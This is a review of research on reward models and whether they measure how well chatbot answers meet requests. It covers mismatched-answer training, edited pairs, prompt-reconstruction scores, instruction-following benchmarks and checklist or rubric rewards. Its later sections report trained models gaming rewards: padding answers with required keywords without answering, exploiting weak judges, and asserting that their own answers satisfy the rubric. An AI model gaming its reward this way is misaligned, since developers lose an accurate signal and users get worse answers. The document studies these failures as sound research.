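Training on a mixed reward could make answers better written without making them less responsive, which is harmless and usually welcome. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this happens. One chatbot they tested scored 44.9% on IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, before training with an ordinary reward model and 45.1% after. They didn't measure how well the answers were written, so we can't tell whether the writing improved.

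Rewarding polish could also reduce responsiveness. Their other chatbot's score fell from 72.8% to 70.1% with the ordinary reward and rose to 78.0% with the version corrected for length bias. The fall is small for a test of roughly 500 prompts and could be partly chance. The gap of nearly 8 points between the two rewards is stronger evidence, and it shows that the harm may be a missed improvement, as in the best-of-16 example, where responsiveness rose but by less than it could have. A developer who compared the chatbot only with its earlier version would not notice the missed improvement. With a simple length penalty, the score fell further, to 65.5%, but scores in arithmetic and coding also fell, so the penalty seems to have damaged the chatbot more generally.

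The most worrying possibility is that polish hides a failure to respond, so that raters approve of answers they would reject on a careful reading. None of these training studies measured whether this happens. The nearest measured case is the chatbot that became more confident as it became less accurate, but a length penalty caused this rather than a reward for polish, and the failure was in factual accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether people were taken in, although Hosking and colleagues' raters did miss more errors in assertive answers. To find out whether polish hides missed requests, researchers could ask ordinary raters how responsive a chatbot's answers are before and after training, and have other people check each answer against every detail of the request. If the raters' scores rose while the detailed checks showed no improvement, polish would be the likely reason.

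## Reward models trained with mismatched answers

To correct a reward model for biases such as length or flattery, a developer first has to decide which ones to remove. She can instead add training pairs that the model can rank correctly only by using the prompt, without identifying specific biases. These pairs need no new human labels, because she can move existing answers between prompts or have a language model edit them.

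### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the method that Mao and colleagues used for comparison, begins with a diagram of the causes of a preference label. The prompt and the two answers together determine a contextual signal, S, which is how much better one answer suits the prompt. The answers alone determine an artifact, A, such as a difference in length or formatting. S affects the label, and A may too. Liu and colleagues want a reward model that ignores A.

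They show that ordinary preference data can't always settle the question, for example when the more responsive answer is always the longer one.

The diagram resembles Mao and colleagues' division of the reward gap, but in the diagram, everything that depends only on the answers is an artifact. This includes clear prose, although the examples Liu and colleagues give are length, formatting and stock phrases.

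To weaken the link between artifacts and labels, they shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt also receives the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts. Each prompt then has six answers, which make 15 pairs, 14 of them new. Eight of the new pairs match one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer is labeled the winner. The other six match two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

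Suppose the prompt is the question about boiling an egg from the fridge, and raters chose the six-minute answer over the guide. One shuffle adds a neatly formatted explanation of tax deductions and a vague paragraph on the same subject. The other adds a limerick about a cat and a poem that doesn't rhyme. For the egg question, the six-minute answer and the guide each beat all four mismatched answers, which tie with one another.

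Many such pairs are too easy to teach a model much. Liu and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary reward model, which reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. They run it on a random half of the new pairs and keep those where its output is at least 0.2 from the target, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. If it gives the six-minute answer a 97% chance of beating the limerick, they drop the pair. If it gives the same answer only a 70% chance against the tax explanation, perhaps because of the formatting, they keep the pair. They also keep the pair of the tax explanation and the limerick if the model gives the explanation an 85% chance, since that pair should be a tie.

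The dataset grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the ordinary model must have missed the target by 0.2 or more on about a third of the new pairs it evaluated. Many of these misses were probably on ties, because training only on winners and losers does little to teach a model to predict 50%.

The ties also build in the assumption that polish should not count when neither answer fits the prompt, a question the prompt swaps left open. Polish can still count when both answers fit the prompt, because the original labels remain in the training data and raters may have rewarded it there. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the enlarged dataset removes the artifact's effect on the label, but their proof uses only the new pairs.

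None of the new pairs helps a reward model choose between the guide and the six-minute answer in the fridge example. Both answers win the same four comparisons, because Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. The new pairs teach a reward model which answers belong to a prompt, which is closer to topicality than to responsiveness.

### Better rankings and shorter answers

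Liu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from the harder chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve, but it is a weaker explanation for why it fell.

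They then trained chatbots with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled five answers and used the reward model to pick the best and worst as a training pair.

| Reward model | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |
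| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |

RRM raised the chatbot's corrected win rate by 19 points and its plain win rate by only 2, while making its answers almost 30% shorter. ODIN, which removes only length from the reward, raised the corrected win rate by 15 points, although its chatbot had a lower plain win rate. Leaving the ties out of RRM made almost no difference, so most of its effect seems to come from the pairs in which a prompt's own answer beats a borrowed one.

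Those pairs also help correct for length, although length isn't measured directly. In the original data, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. A borrowed answer is about as likely to be longer than the answer it is paired with as shorter, and the filter keeps the pairs in which the ordinary model scored the borrowed answer too highly, presumably often because it was longer. In the enlarged dataset, chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones.

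The method can also work on artifacts that nobody has listed. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and trained both kinds of reward model on this data. They then added the phrase at random to a chatbot's answers and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

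### Edits to one quality at a time

A pair of answers that differ only in whether they deal with the fridge usually requires new text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes CROME, a method that uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new text. Gemini first lists five qualities that should decide how good an answer to a particular prompt is, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a rejected answer to improve one of these qualities, or a chosen answer to make one worse, while changing as little else as it can.

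CROME also needs pairs that teach the reward model to ignore style. Like RRM, it puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewording an answer while keeping its content and labeling the two versions a tie. They left this out of their main method, partly because rewording can accidentally change the content. For example, turning the guide's table into sentences could easily lose a row.

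| Kind of pair | Example | Label | Part of the main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quality improved | The guide, and a version with times for eggs from the fridge | The new version wins | Yes |
| One quality made worse | The six-minute answer, and a version that says "a few minutes" | The original wins | Yes |
| Unrelated question | Either pair above, under a question about tax | Tie | Yes |
| Reworded | The six-minute answer, and the same advice in other words | Tie | No |
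| Content matched | The six-minute answer, and the guide rewritten to give the same advice in its own style | Tie | No |

The unrelated question also corrects for side effects of the edits. A more accurate version of the guide will probably be longer, so a reward model might learn to reward length. Treating the two versions as tied when they answer the tax question discourages this.

Srivastava and colleagues trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, again starting from Gemma 2 9B. The table includes two parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025) and reWordBench, which rewords or reformats RewardBench's examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning.

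| Accuracy on | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 58.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| RewardBench 2, exact instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |

The last two rows help distinguish responsiveness from merely staying on topic. Each Focus example has one real answer to a prompt and three bad ones that a language model wrote for slightly altered versions of the prompt. An answer about room-temperature eggs could be one of the bad ones, so Focus is closer to the fridge problem than RRM's training pairs are. Both methods improved on ordinary training by at least 15 points, which suggests that learning from obvious mismatches also helps with subtler ones.

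The last row tests instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Neither method clearly helped on these. This part of the benchmark has only 160 prompts, so the differences between the three models could be chance. But guessing would score 25%, and none of the models did much better. Mismatched training seems to teach a reward model to recognize which question an answer belongs to, but not whether the answer meets all of the question's conditions.

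Most of CROME's lead over RRM came from the edits to single qualities. With those edits alone, CROME led by 3.5 points on RewardBench. Adding ties under unrelated questions raised the lead to 5.4 points, while adding either kind of style tie left it at 3.3 or 3.4. On reWordBench, CROME led by 9.2 points with the edits alone, 8.1 after adding unrelated questions, 9.9 after adding rewording and 12.5 after adding matched content. Style ties therefore seem to make a reward model harder to distract without making it more accurate in general.

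Chatbots trained on CROME's rewards improved less than the reward models did. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.4% with the ordinary reward model, 56.2% with RRM and 59.9% with CROME. Without the correction, all three win rates were between 77% and 80%. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained with RRM wrote slightly longer answers than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, so RRM's effect on length is not reliable.

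### Who decides which qualities matter

In CROME, a language model decides. If Gemini overlooks the fridge when it lists the five qualities, probably no edit will deal with it.

CROME's accuracy depends somewhat on which language model makes the lists and the edits. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell to 85.2% on RewardBench and from about 73% to 68% on reWordBench, still higher than RRM's. To test whether CROME merely copies the language models' judgments, Srivastava and colleagues also had the two models judge RewardBench directly. Each scored 2 to 3 points lower than the reward model trained on its edits. This is good evidence against simple copying, but the researchers used no special prompting, and a more careful prompt might have closed the gap.

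The lists don't separate responsiveness from general quality either. In one published example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. Gemini makes a rejected answer more accurate in one version and more concise in another, and both changes would improve most answers. In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues deliberately used a list of superficial features that included fluency, emoji and length, so the method doesn't settle whether good writing is a quality or a bias.

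### Rebuilding the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to measure the match between prompt and answer directly. Their method, CARP, assumes that if an answer addresses a prompt faithfully, a program should be able to work out the prompt from it. The program, called a decoder, predicts the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning inside a language model. The score is the squared distance between the prediction and the real embedding:

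s(x, y) = ‖L u(y) + b − e(x)‖².

Here e(x) is the embedding of prompt x, u(y) is a numerical description of answer y, and the decoder learns L and b. A lower score means a closer match.

Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. What the four answers share should come mainly from the prompt, and their differences in style should average out. The description u(y) comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text by a small number of active features, in this case 192.

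They then add the scores to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k[s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)]),

where k sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the reward gap is 1, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.31. If the chosen answer matches the prompt better and the new term is −1, the loss rises to 0.69 and training works harder to widen the gap. If the chosen answer matches worse and the term is +1, the loss falls to 0.13 and the pair has little influence. CARP thus gives more weight to labels that agree with the matching score.

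Lu and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward becomes the ordinary reward minus k times s. In effect, CARP combines a score learned from raters with one from a program.

For the larger reward model, k is 64,000. If all the scores are reported in the same units, a difference of 0.0001 shifts the sum by 6.4, equivalent to a 99.8% chance of winning. Labels that agree with the term would then get nearly full weight, and the rest almost none.

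On RewardBench, the larger model's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose k by its results on RewardBench. When they used the larger model to pick the best of eight answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9% and the plain win rate didn't change.

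### What a result near 50% means

Lu and colleagues also tested the matching score by itself on 300 pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o mini rewrote each chosen answer to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. The original scored higher than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. The chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one 48.7% of the time, no better than chance.

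They regard the second result as a strength because they think it shows that the score is independent of human preference and so adds something the labels lack. Their results table lists 50% as the target.

This is hard to accept if the score measures how well an answer does what the user asked. Raters care about that, so their choices should agree with the score at least slightly more often than chance. When Lu and colleagues argue for the new loss, they themselves assume that chosen answers usually capture the prompt's intention better than rejected ones.

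Both answers in most pairs may have been on topic and equally responsive. If so, even an excellent measure of responsiveness would score near 50%. This may well explain the scores on many of the helpfulness pairs.

It doesn't explain the mathematics pairs. A solution with the wrong result doesn't do what the user asked, however closely it follows the problem, so a measure of responsiveness should favour the correct one. The matching score favoured the correct solution only 47% of the time. It seems more likely that the score detects an answer's subject, not whether the answer fulfils the request. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward answers that are on topic but wrong.

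The 87.7% is consistent with this, because the rewrites keep the content and so help the user about as much as the originals. In one example, the user asks whether tacos are a Mexican dish, and the chosen answer explains that they originated in Mexico. The rewrite gives the same explanation but opens with "Absolutely!" and adds several lines of praise for tacos. The chosen answer scored 0.7713 and the rewrite 0.7767. The question was apparently harder for the decoder to recover from the padded text, which makes the score useful against padding and flattery.

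The claim that the score is independent of preference also depends on how the decoder represents the answer. With an ordinary embedding in place of the sparse features, the score favoured the chosen answer in 60% of 300 pairs, well above chance. Even with the sparse features, chosen answers matched their prompts slightly better than rejected ones in the 70,000 training pairs, so the score is weakly related to preference rather than independent of it.

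A more responsive answer can also match the subject less closely. The six-minute answer never mentions an egg, a fridge or a yolk, because the user knows what she asked. The guide mentions eggs and yolks throughout, so a decoder could probably reconstruct the question better from it. An answer that repeated the question word for word and then gave the wrong time might score better than either.

CARP helped reward models favor answers that stayed on topic. Lu and colleagues lengthened each answer in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted away from the question. On the helpfulness examples, the larger reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time after ordinary training and 64% of the time with CARP. A test of responsiveness would need two on-topic answers, one of which misses a detail of the request.

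### Refusals

When a request is dangerous, the better answer may do nothing that the user asked. If someone wants to know how to break into a neighbour's house, "I can't help with that" gives a decoder almost no information, while detailed instructions give it a lot. CARP's new term then favours the instructions, even when raters chose the refusal.

Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the chosen answer scores more than 0.005 above the rejected one, which happened in about 7% of the training pairs. On RewardBench's safety questions, their smaller reward model scored 83.2% after ordinary training. With CARP, it scored 65.7% when the threshold was set so high that the term almost always stayed on, and 79.1% when the threshold was 0.005.

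The switch also doesn't distinguish refusals from other poor matches. If raters chose a polished answer that had little to do with the prompt, the switch still turns the term off, even though CARP is supposed to discount this kind of label.

RRM may have a similar problem. "I can't help with that" is a suitable reply to almost any dangerous request, but if it comes from another prompt, RRM ranks it below both answers written for the current prompt, even when one of them contains harmful instructions. This could be why RRM lowered safety accuracy in two later comparisons, from 77.5% to 74.7% in Srivastava and colleagues' tests and from 89.7% to 81.0% in Lu and colleagues'. But it raised safety accuracy in Liu and colleagues' own tests, so the effect must also depend on the data or the training method.

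CROME raised safety accuracy to 87.1%, probably because a language model can list harmlessness among the qualities that matter for a dangerous request. The list then describes what a good chatbot should do rather than what the user asked for.

A developer who wants a separate responsiveness score could give every refusal a low mark and rely on a safety rule to favor refusing dangerous requests. The score would still measure only responsiveness, and it would also expose refusals of harmless requests. Or she could count a justified refusal as responsive, much as Google lets a page's trustworthiness affect its Needs Met rating. The score would then be safer to use alone, but raters would have to agree on which requests a chatbot should refuse, and the disagreements over safety in MultiPref suggest they may not.

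## Tests and rewards based on instruction-following alone

A reward model can do well on an ordinary preference benchmark just by recognising good writing. To test whether it can judge responsiveness, researchers need pairs in which the less responsive answer looks at least as good as the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, LLMBar. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone or a neater format.

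### Pairs with a misleading answer

Each pair in the largest group of misleading pairs starts from two similar instructions. If the first is the question about an egg from the fridge, the second might be about an egg left on the counter all day. A weak language model answers the first, and a better writer, usually a stronger model, answers the second. Zeng and colleagues then present both as answers to the first instruction. The second answer tends to read better, but it answers the wrong question, as the guide to boiling eggs does.

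Zeng and colleagues tested several ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs and dropped those that the judges mostly got right. They also checked the rest by hand and changed or removed any pair without a clearly better answer. Two experts who hadn't built the pairs then agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. Agreement on two ordinary preference datasets was about 65%. People probably agree less about responsiveness in general, because Zeng and colleagues had removed the debatable cases.

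On the misleading pairs, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time with a plain prompt and 81% when the prompt told it to prioritize following the instruction. A reward model trained on human preferences was right on 70% of the more natural pairs but only 38% of the misleading ones. The 38% partly reflects the filter, which kept the pairs that ChatGPT misjudged. A reward model that favors the same kinds of responses as ChatGPT would do badly on those pairs even if it did better on unfiltered ones.

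Reward models now do much better on this test. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *IF-RewardBench* that a Skywork V2 reward model was right on 88% of the misleading pairs, about as often as Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's general language models. Some of the gain may come from developers tuning their models to the test, which has been public since 2023.

### From the right question to the exact instruction

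The Focus part of *RewardBench 2* follows LLMBar's design. For the part on exact instructions, the researchers added a constraint to each prompt, such as avoiding the letter u, then collected answers from several chatbots and checked them with a program. They also tried to make sure that the answer that followed the constraint wasn't worse in other ways.

Like the reward models trained with mismatched answers, the leading reward models of 2025 did far better on Focus than on exact instructions. URM chose the right answer on 97.6% of the Focus examples but only 45.0% of those with exact instructions. A larger reward model, QRM-Gemma, scored 95.4% and 37.2%.

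Part of the difficulty is counting. A reward model that scores a text in a single pass may miss a stray "u" for the same reason a human reader would, but it wouldn't necessarily miss the fridge too. A broader test needs conditions about meaning as well as form, with labels for each condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) criticises LLMBar on this point, because a preference for one answer doesn't establish that the answer followed the instruction.

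### IF-RewardBench

Wen and colleagues' benchmark has 842 instructions with an average of just over five constraints each. The constraints cover content, style, role-play, length and format. For most instructions, a language model drafted a checklist of the constraints and people corrected it. A single chatbot wrote eight answers to each instruction, to limit differences in writing style.

Two raters independently marked whether each answer met each constraint that no program could check. Another person settled their disagreements and checked about a third of the other answers. The first two raters' kappa was 0.67, higher than in most studies of relevance and preference, perhaps because raters have less to interpret in a yes-or-no question about one condition.

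Wen and colleagues then ranked one answer above another only if it met every item that the other met and at least one more. Suppose answer A meets items 1 and 2, B meets items 1, 2 and 3, and C meets items 1 and 4. B beats A, but C is not ranked against either. This way, nobody has to decide whether item 3 matters more than item 4. They call the rankings for each instruction a preference graph.

People also reviewed these rankings and kept 71%. They removed pairs that differed a lot in style or in which the answer that followed the instructions less closely was better written. This makes the benchmark a purer test of responsiveness than most, but it leaves out cases where the less responsive answer is more polished, which LLMBar was designed to test.

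The table gives Wen and colleagues' results on all three tests for judges that saw no checklist. The last column is Kendall's correlation with the human rankings.

| Judge | LLMBar, misleading pairs | RewardBench 2, exact instructions | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 0.288 |
| Skywork V2 reward model, 8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 0.133 |
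| Llama 3.1 reward model, 70B | 81.5% | 38.8% | 0.124 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20B | 71.8% | 34.4% | 0.040 |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.133 would mean ranking about 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.513 would mean about 76%. Skywork V2 and Gemini 3 Flash have almost the same score on LLMBar but very different scores on IF-RewardBench. An ordinary reward model can now detect an answer to the wrong question, but it is still poor at identifying which of two answers to the right question missed a condition.

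Judges did better when they had the checklist and marked each item separately. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation rose to 0.572, and GLM-4.6, an open model, rose from 0.270 to 0.422. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. This favours asking narrow questions over one overall choice. But the checklist also gave the judges an advantage, because people had already corrected it and the correct rankings were based on it. A judge that had to write its own list might overlook the same conditions it overlooks now.

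The difference matters less when a judge only has to pick a good answer. On 300 new instructions with eight answers each, GPT-5 mini chose answers that met 86% of the constraints, and Skywork V2 chose answers that met 82%. Llama 3.1 8B, whose rankings on the benchmark were no better than chance, chose answers that met 80%. So Skywork V2 probably improved on a random choice by about two percentage points and GPT-5 mini by about six.

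### A checklist without the question

In one of Wen and colleagues' published examples, the developer's standing instructions require exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best vacation spot and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark gives priority to the developer, so its checklist has the three items below. The first two answers come from the benchmark, and the third is invented.

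| Checklist item | One sentence about Algiers in double quotation marks | Two sentences about Algiers in single quotation marks | "I had soup for lunch." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer is in double quotation marks | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has fewer than two sentences | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has at least one sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checklist has no item for whether the answer gives a reason to visit Algiers. This does little harm in the benchmark, where both answers give one. But if a developer used the checklist as a reward, the sentence about soup would get full marks.

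Many judges also preferred the second answer in cases like this one. Skywork V2's correlation with the official rankings was −0.489 on instructions from the same source. Wen and colleagues treat this preference as an error, since chatbots should follow the developer when instructions conflict. But if "the request" means what the user wants, the second answer is more responsive. Anyone who scores responsiveness separately therefore has to decide whether to measure it against the developer's instructions or the user's.

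### Training on constraints that a program can check

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used program checks as a reward. They wrote 29 new types of constraint, each with a short Python function that tests whether an answer obeys it, and added 25 from an existing benchmark, IFEval. They attached up to six constraints to ordinary prompts. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt. Training reinforced the answers that passed more of the checks, and no reward model judged anything else about them.

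They tested the chatbots on IFEval and on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 types of constraint that didn't appear in training. One requires two statements for every question in the response. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot that had already been through preference training. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives its win rate on ordinary requests.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
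|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the chatbot only for passing program checks made it much better at following constraints, even unfamiliar ones, but its win rate on ordinary requests fell by more than a third. Its accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it hadn't simply become less capable.

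Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers to the constrained prompts as if the constraints weren't there. It rated the original chatbot's answers higher. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary in which each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet is unlikely to be good. Following such constraints can't explain the fall on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts don't have them. The AlpacaEval judge may also score polished answers higher, so part of the fall could be a loss of style.

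In their most extreme example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The published answer just repeats the keywords in bold. A program that counts words and highlights would presumably pass it, although the answer doesn't attempt the question. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to exploit a narrow responsiveness score, just as it can learn to exploit a reward for length.

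To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added an ordinary preference reward model. An answer that earns credit from the program gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above a threshold close to the average score, and loses half a point otherwise. With a single constraint worth 1 point, an answer that follows the constraint therefore gets 2 points if it scores above the threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't, while an answer that violates the constraint gets 0 however good it is.

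The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the drop in compliance as slight, which seems too generous for IFBench. The two runs also differed in some training settings, so the comparison isn't exact. In this scheme, the preference reward is meant to check whether the answer addresses the main request, which the supposed measure of instruction-following had left out.

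The form of the reward also mattered. When Pyatkin and colleagues turned the program's verdicts into preference pairs and trained with DPO, the chatbot scored 79.7 on IFEval. When they trained it directly on the verdicts, with the same prompts, it scored 89.7. A preference pair records only that one answer followed every instruction and the other didn't, while the direct reward gives partial credit. But the direct method also trains on new answers the chatbot writes during training, which may explain much of its advantage.

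### Checklists drawn from the request

No simple program can check whether an answer allows for an egg having been in the fridge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a checklist for each of 130,000 prompts from real users. Four small models first answer each prompt, with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, then uses those answers to write yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.

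The same large model scores an answer from 0 to 100 on each item. Because a single score is noisy, it scores each item 25 times and takes the average. If a program can check an item exactly, as with a required keyword, the model writes that program, and the program's result counts equally with the average score. The answer's total is the weighted average over all the items.

A checklist for the egg question might look like this, with invented weights and scores:

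| Item | Weight | Six-minute answer | Guide to boiling eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give a time for a runny yolk? | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Is the time right for an egg from the fridge? | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Does it say when to start timing? | 50 | 95 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 93 | 58 |

The guide's table and peeling tip don't raise its score, because no item covers them. The low score on the second item also shows what the guide did wrong, which a preference label can't do.

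Viswanathan and colleagues took two answers to each prompt and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on these pairs with DPO and compared it with versions for which other judges chose the better answer in each pair.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval, all constraints met | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length |
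|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 70.4% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B without a checklist | 68.9% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B with a checklist | 72.6% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 37.1% |

The checklist did best on the first three tests, which measure whether answers meet stated requirements. Skywork, a strong reward model, did best on the last two, which measure how often a judge prefers the whole answer. The paper's title is too broad, because checklists were better only for following instructions.

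The judge relied on Qwen2.5 72B both with and without a checklist, so the improvement must come from the lists and the way the judge used them. The largest gain on FollowBench was for constraints on content, which narrow down what counts as a valid answer, as "straight from the fridge" does. The chatbot met all of these constraints 60.0% of the time before training, 66.4% after training with checklists and 52.8% after training with Skywork.

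These checklists measure some general quality as well as responsiveness. One of the published lists checks whether the text has a logical flow and is concise. Viswanathan and colleagues also added the same general item to every request-specific list, because early versions of the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. This item checks whether the response addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

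Checklists also give a grader no reason to mark down an answer that complies with a harmful request. When Viswanathan and colleagues used checklist scores to choose between the answers in RewardBench, accuracy on safety was 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. They don't offer the method as a substitute for safety training. It also takes a lot of computation, since scoring the pairs for all 130,000 prompts took about four days on eight high-end processors.

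### Rubrics that reward worse answers

By 2026, developers were also using weighted checklists, usually called rubrics, directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. If s is 1 when an answer meets an item and 0 when it doesn't, and w is the item's weight, the reward is usually

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

A high reward can be misleading because the judge credits rubric items that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others, and had three leading language models check the results.

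The policy learned to exploit the weak judge's mistakes. Early in medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the items for which the policy had newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of all the mistakes, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic, not that it made the required point. So a judge can treat an answer as responsive just because it is on topic, even when the judge has a precise question to check.

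Self-praise in an answer can also influence the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies learned to state that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Scores fell when a judge regraded those answers with instructions to ignore such claims. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks for 41% of the prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones on those prompts.

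A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' three checkers preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

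The fall in relevance matters most for a responsiveness score, because the rubrics were specific to each prompt and should have kept the policy on topic. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The policy could therefore score higher by writing more, and its answers did become longer and include more false claims. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to see whether the problem went away. They also trained only once in each setting.

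*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations, at two model sizes and in every repetition. Training raised the coverage score by 5 points and lowered the score for appropriateness, which wasn't part of the reward, by 28. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs and another preferred it in nearly all of them. All the judges were language models, so they may share some preferences, but they came from different developers and agreed on the direction of the effect.

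### Passing every item

Suppose a checklist for the egg question requires an answer to give a time in minutes, mention an egg from the fridge, mention a runny yolk, specify when to start timing and fit in one sentence. This answer passes all five items: "For a runny yolk, boil an egg straight from the fridge for four to twelve minutes, starting when it goes into boiling water." But it is useless, because four to twelve minutes covers everything from a barely cooked egg to a hard-boiled one.

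A good answer would pass these items, but so can a bad one, because they describe features that good answers usually have and don't test whether the user will get an egg with a runny yolk. A developer could add an item requiring a range of no more than a minute, but the policy could then answer "eleven to twelve minutes", which passes and produces a hard yolk. She could require the right time, but the judge would then need the correct time to compare against. For an open-ended request, such as advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, she might never finish the list.

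A good answer sometimes has to fail an obvious checklist item. When a chatbot answers from supplied documents and they don't contain the answer, it should tell the user so. If the user asked for a time, a checklist item that requires only that the answer give one would favour an unsupported answer over this honest reply. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the honest reply higher only 8% of the time. They labelled whether each answer addressed the question separately from whether the documents supported it, and used both labels to build 4,000 training pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs scored the honest reply higher between 66% and 83% of the time.

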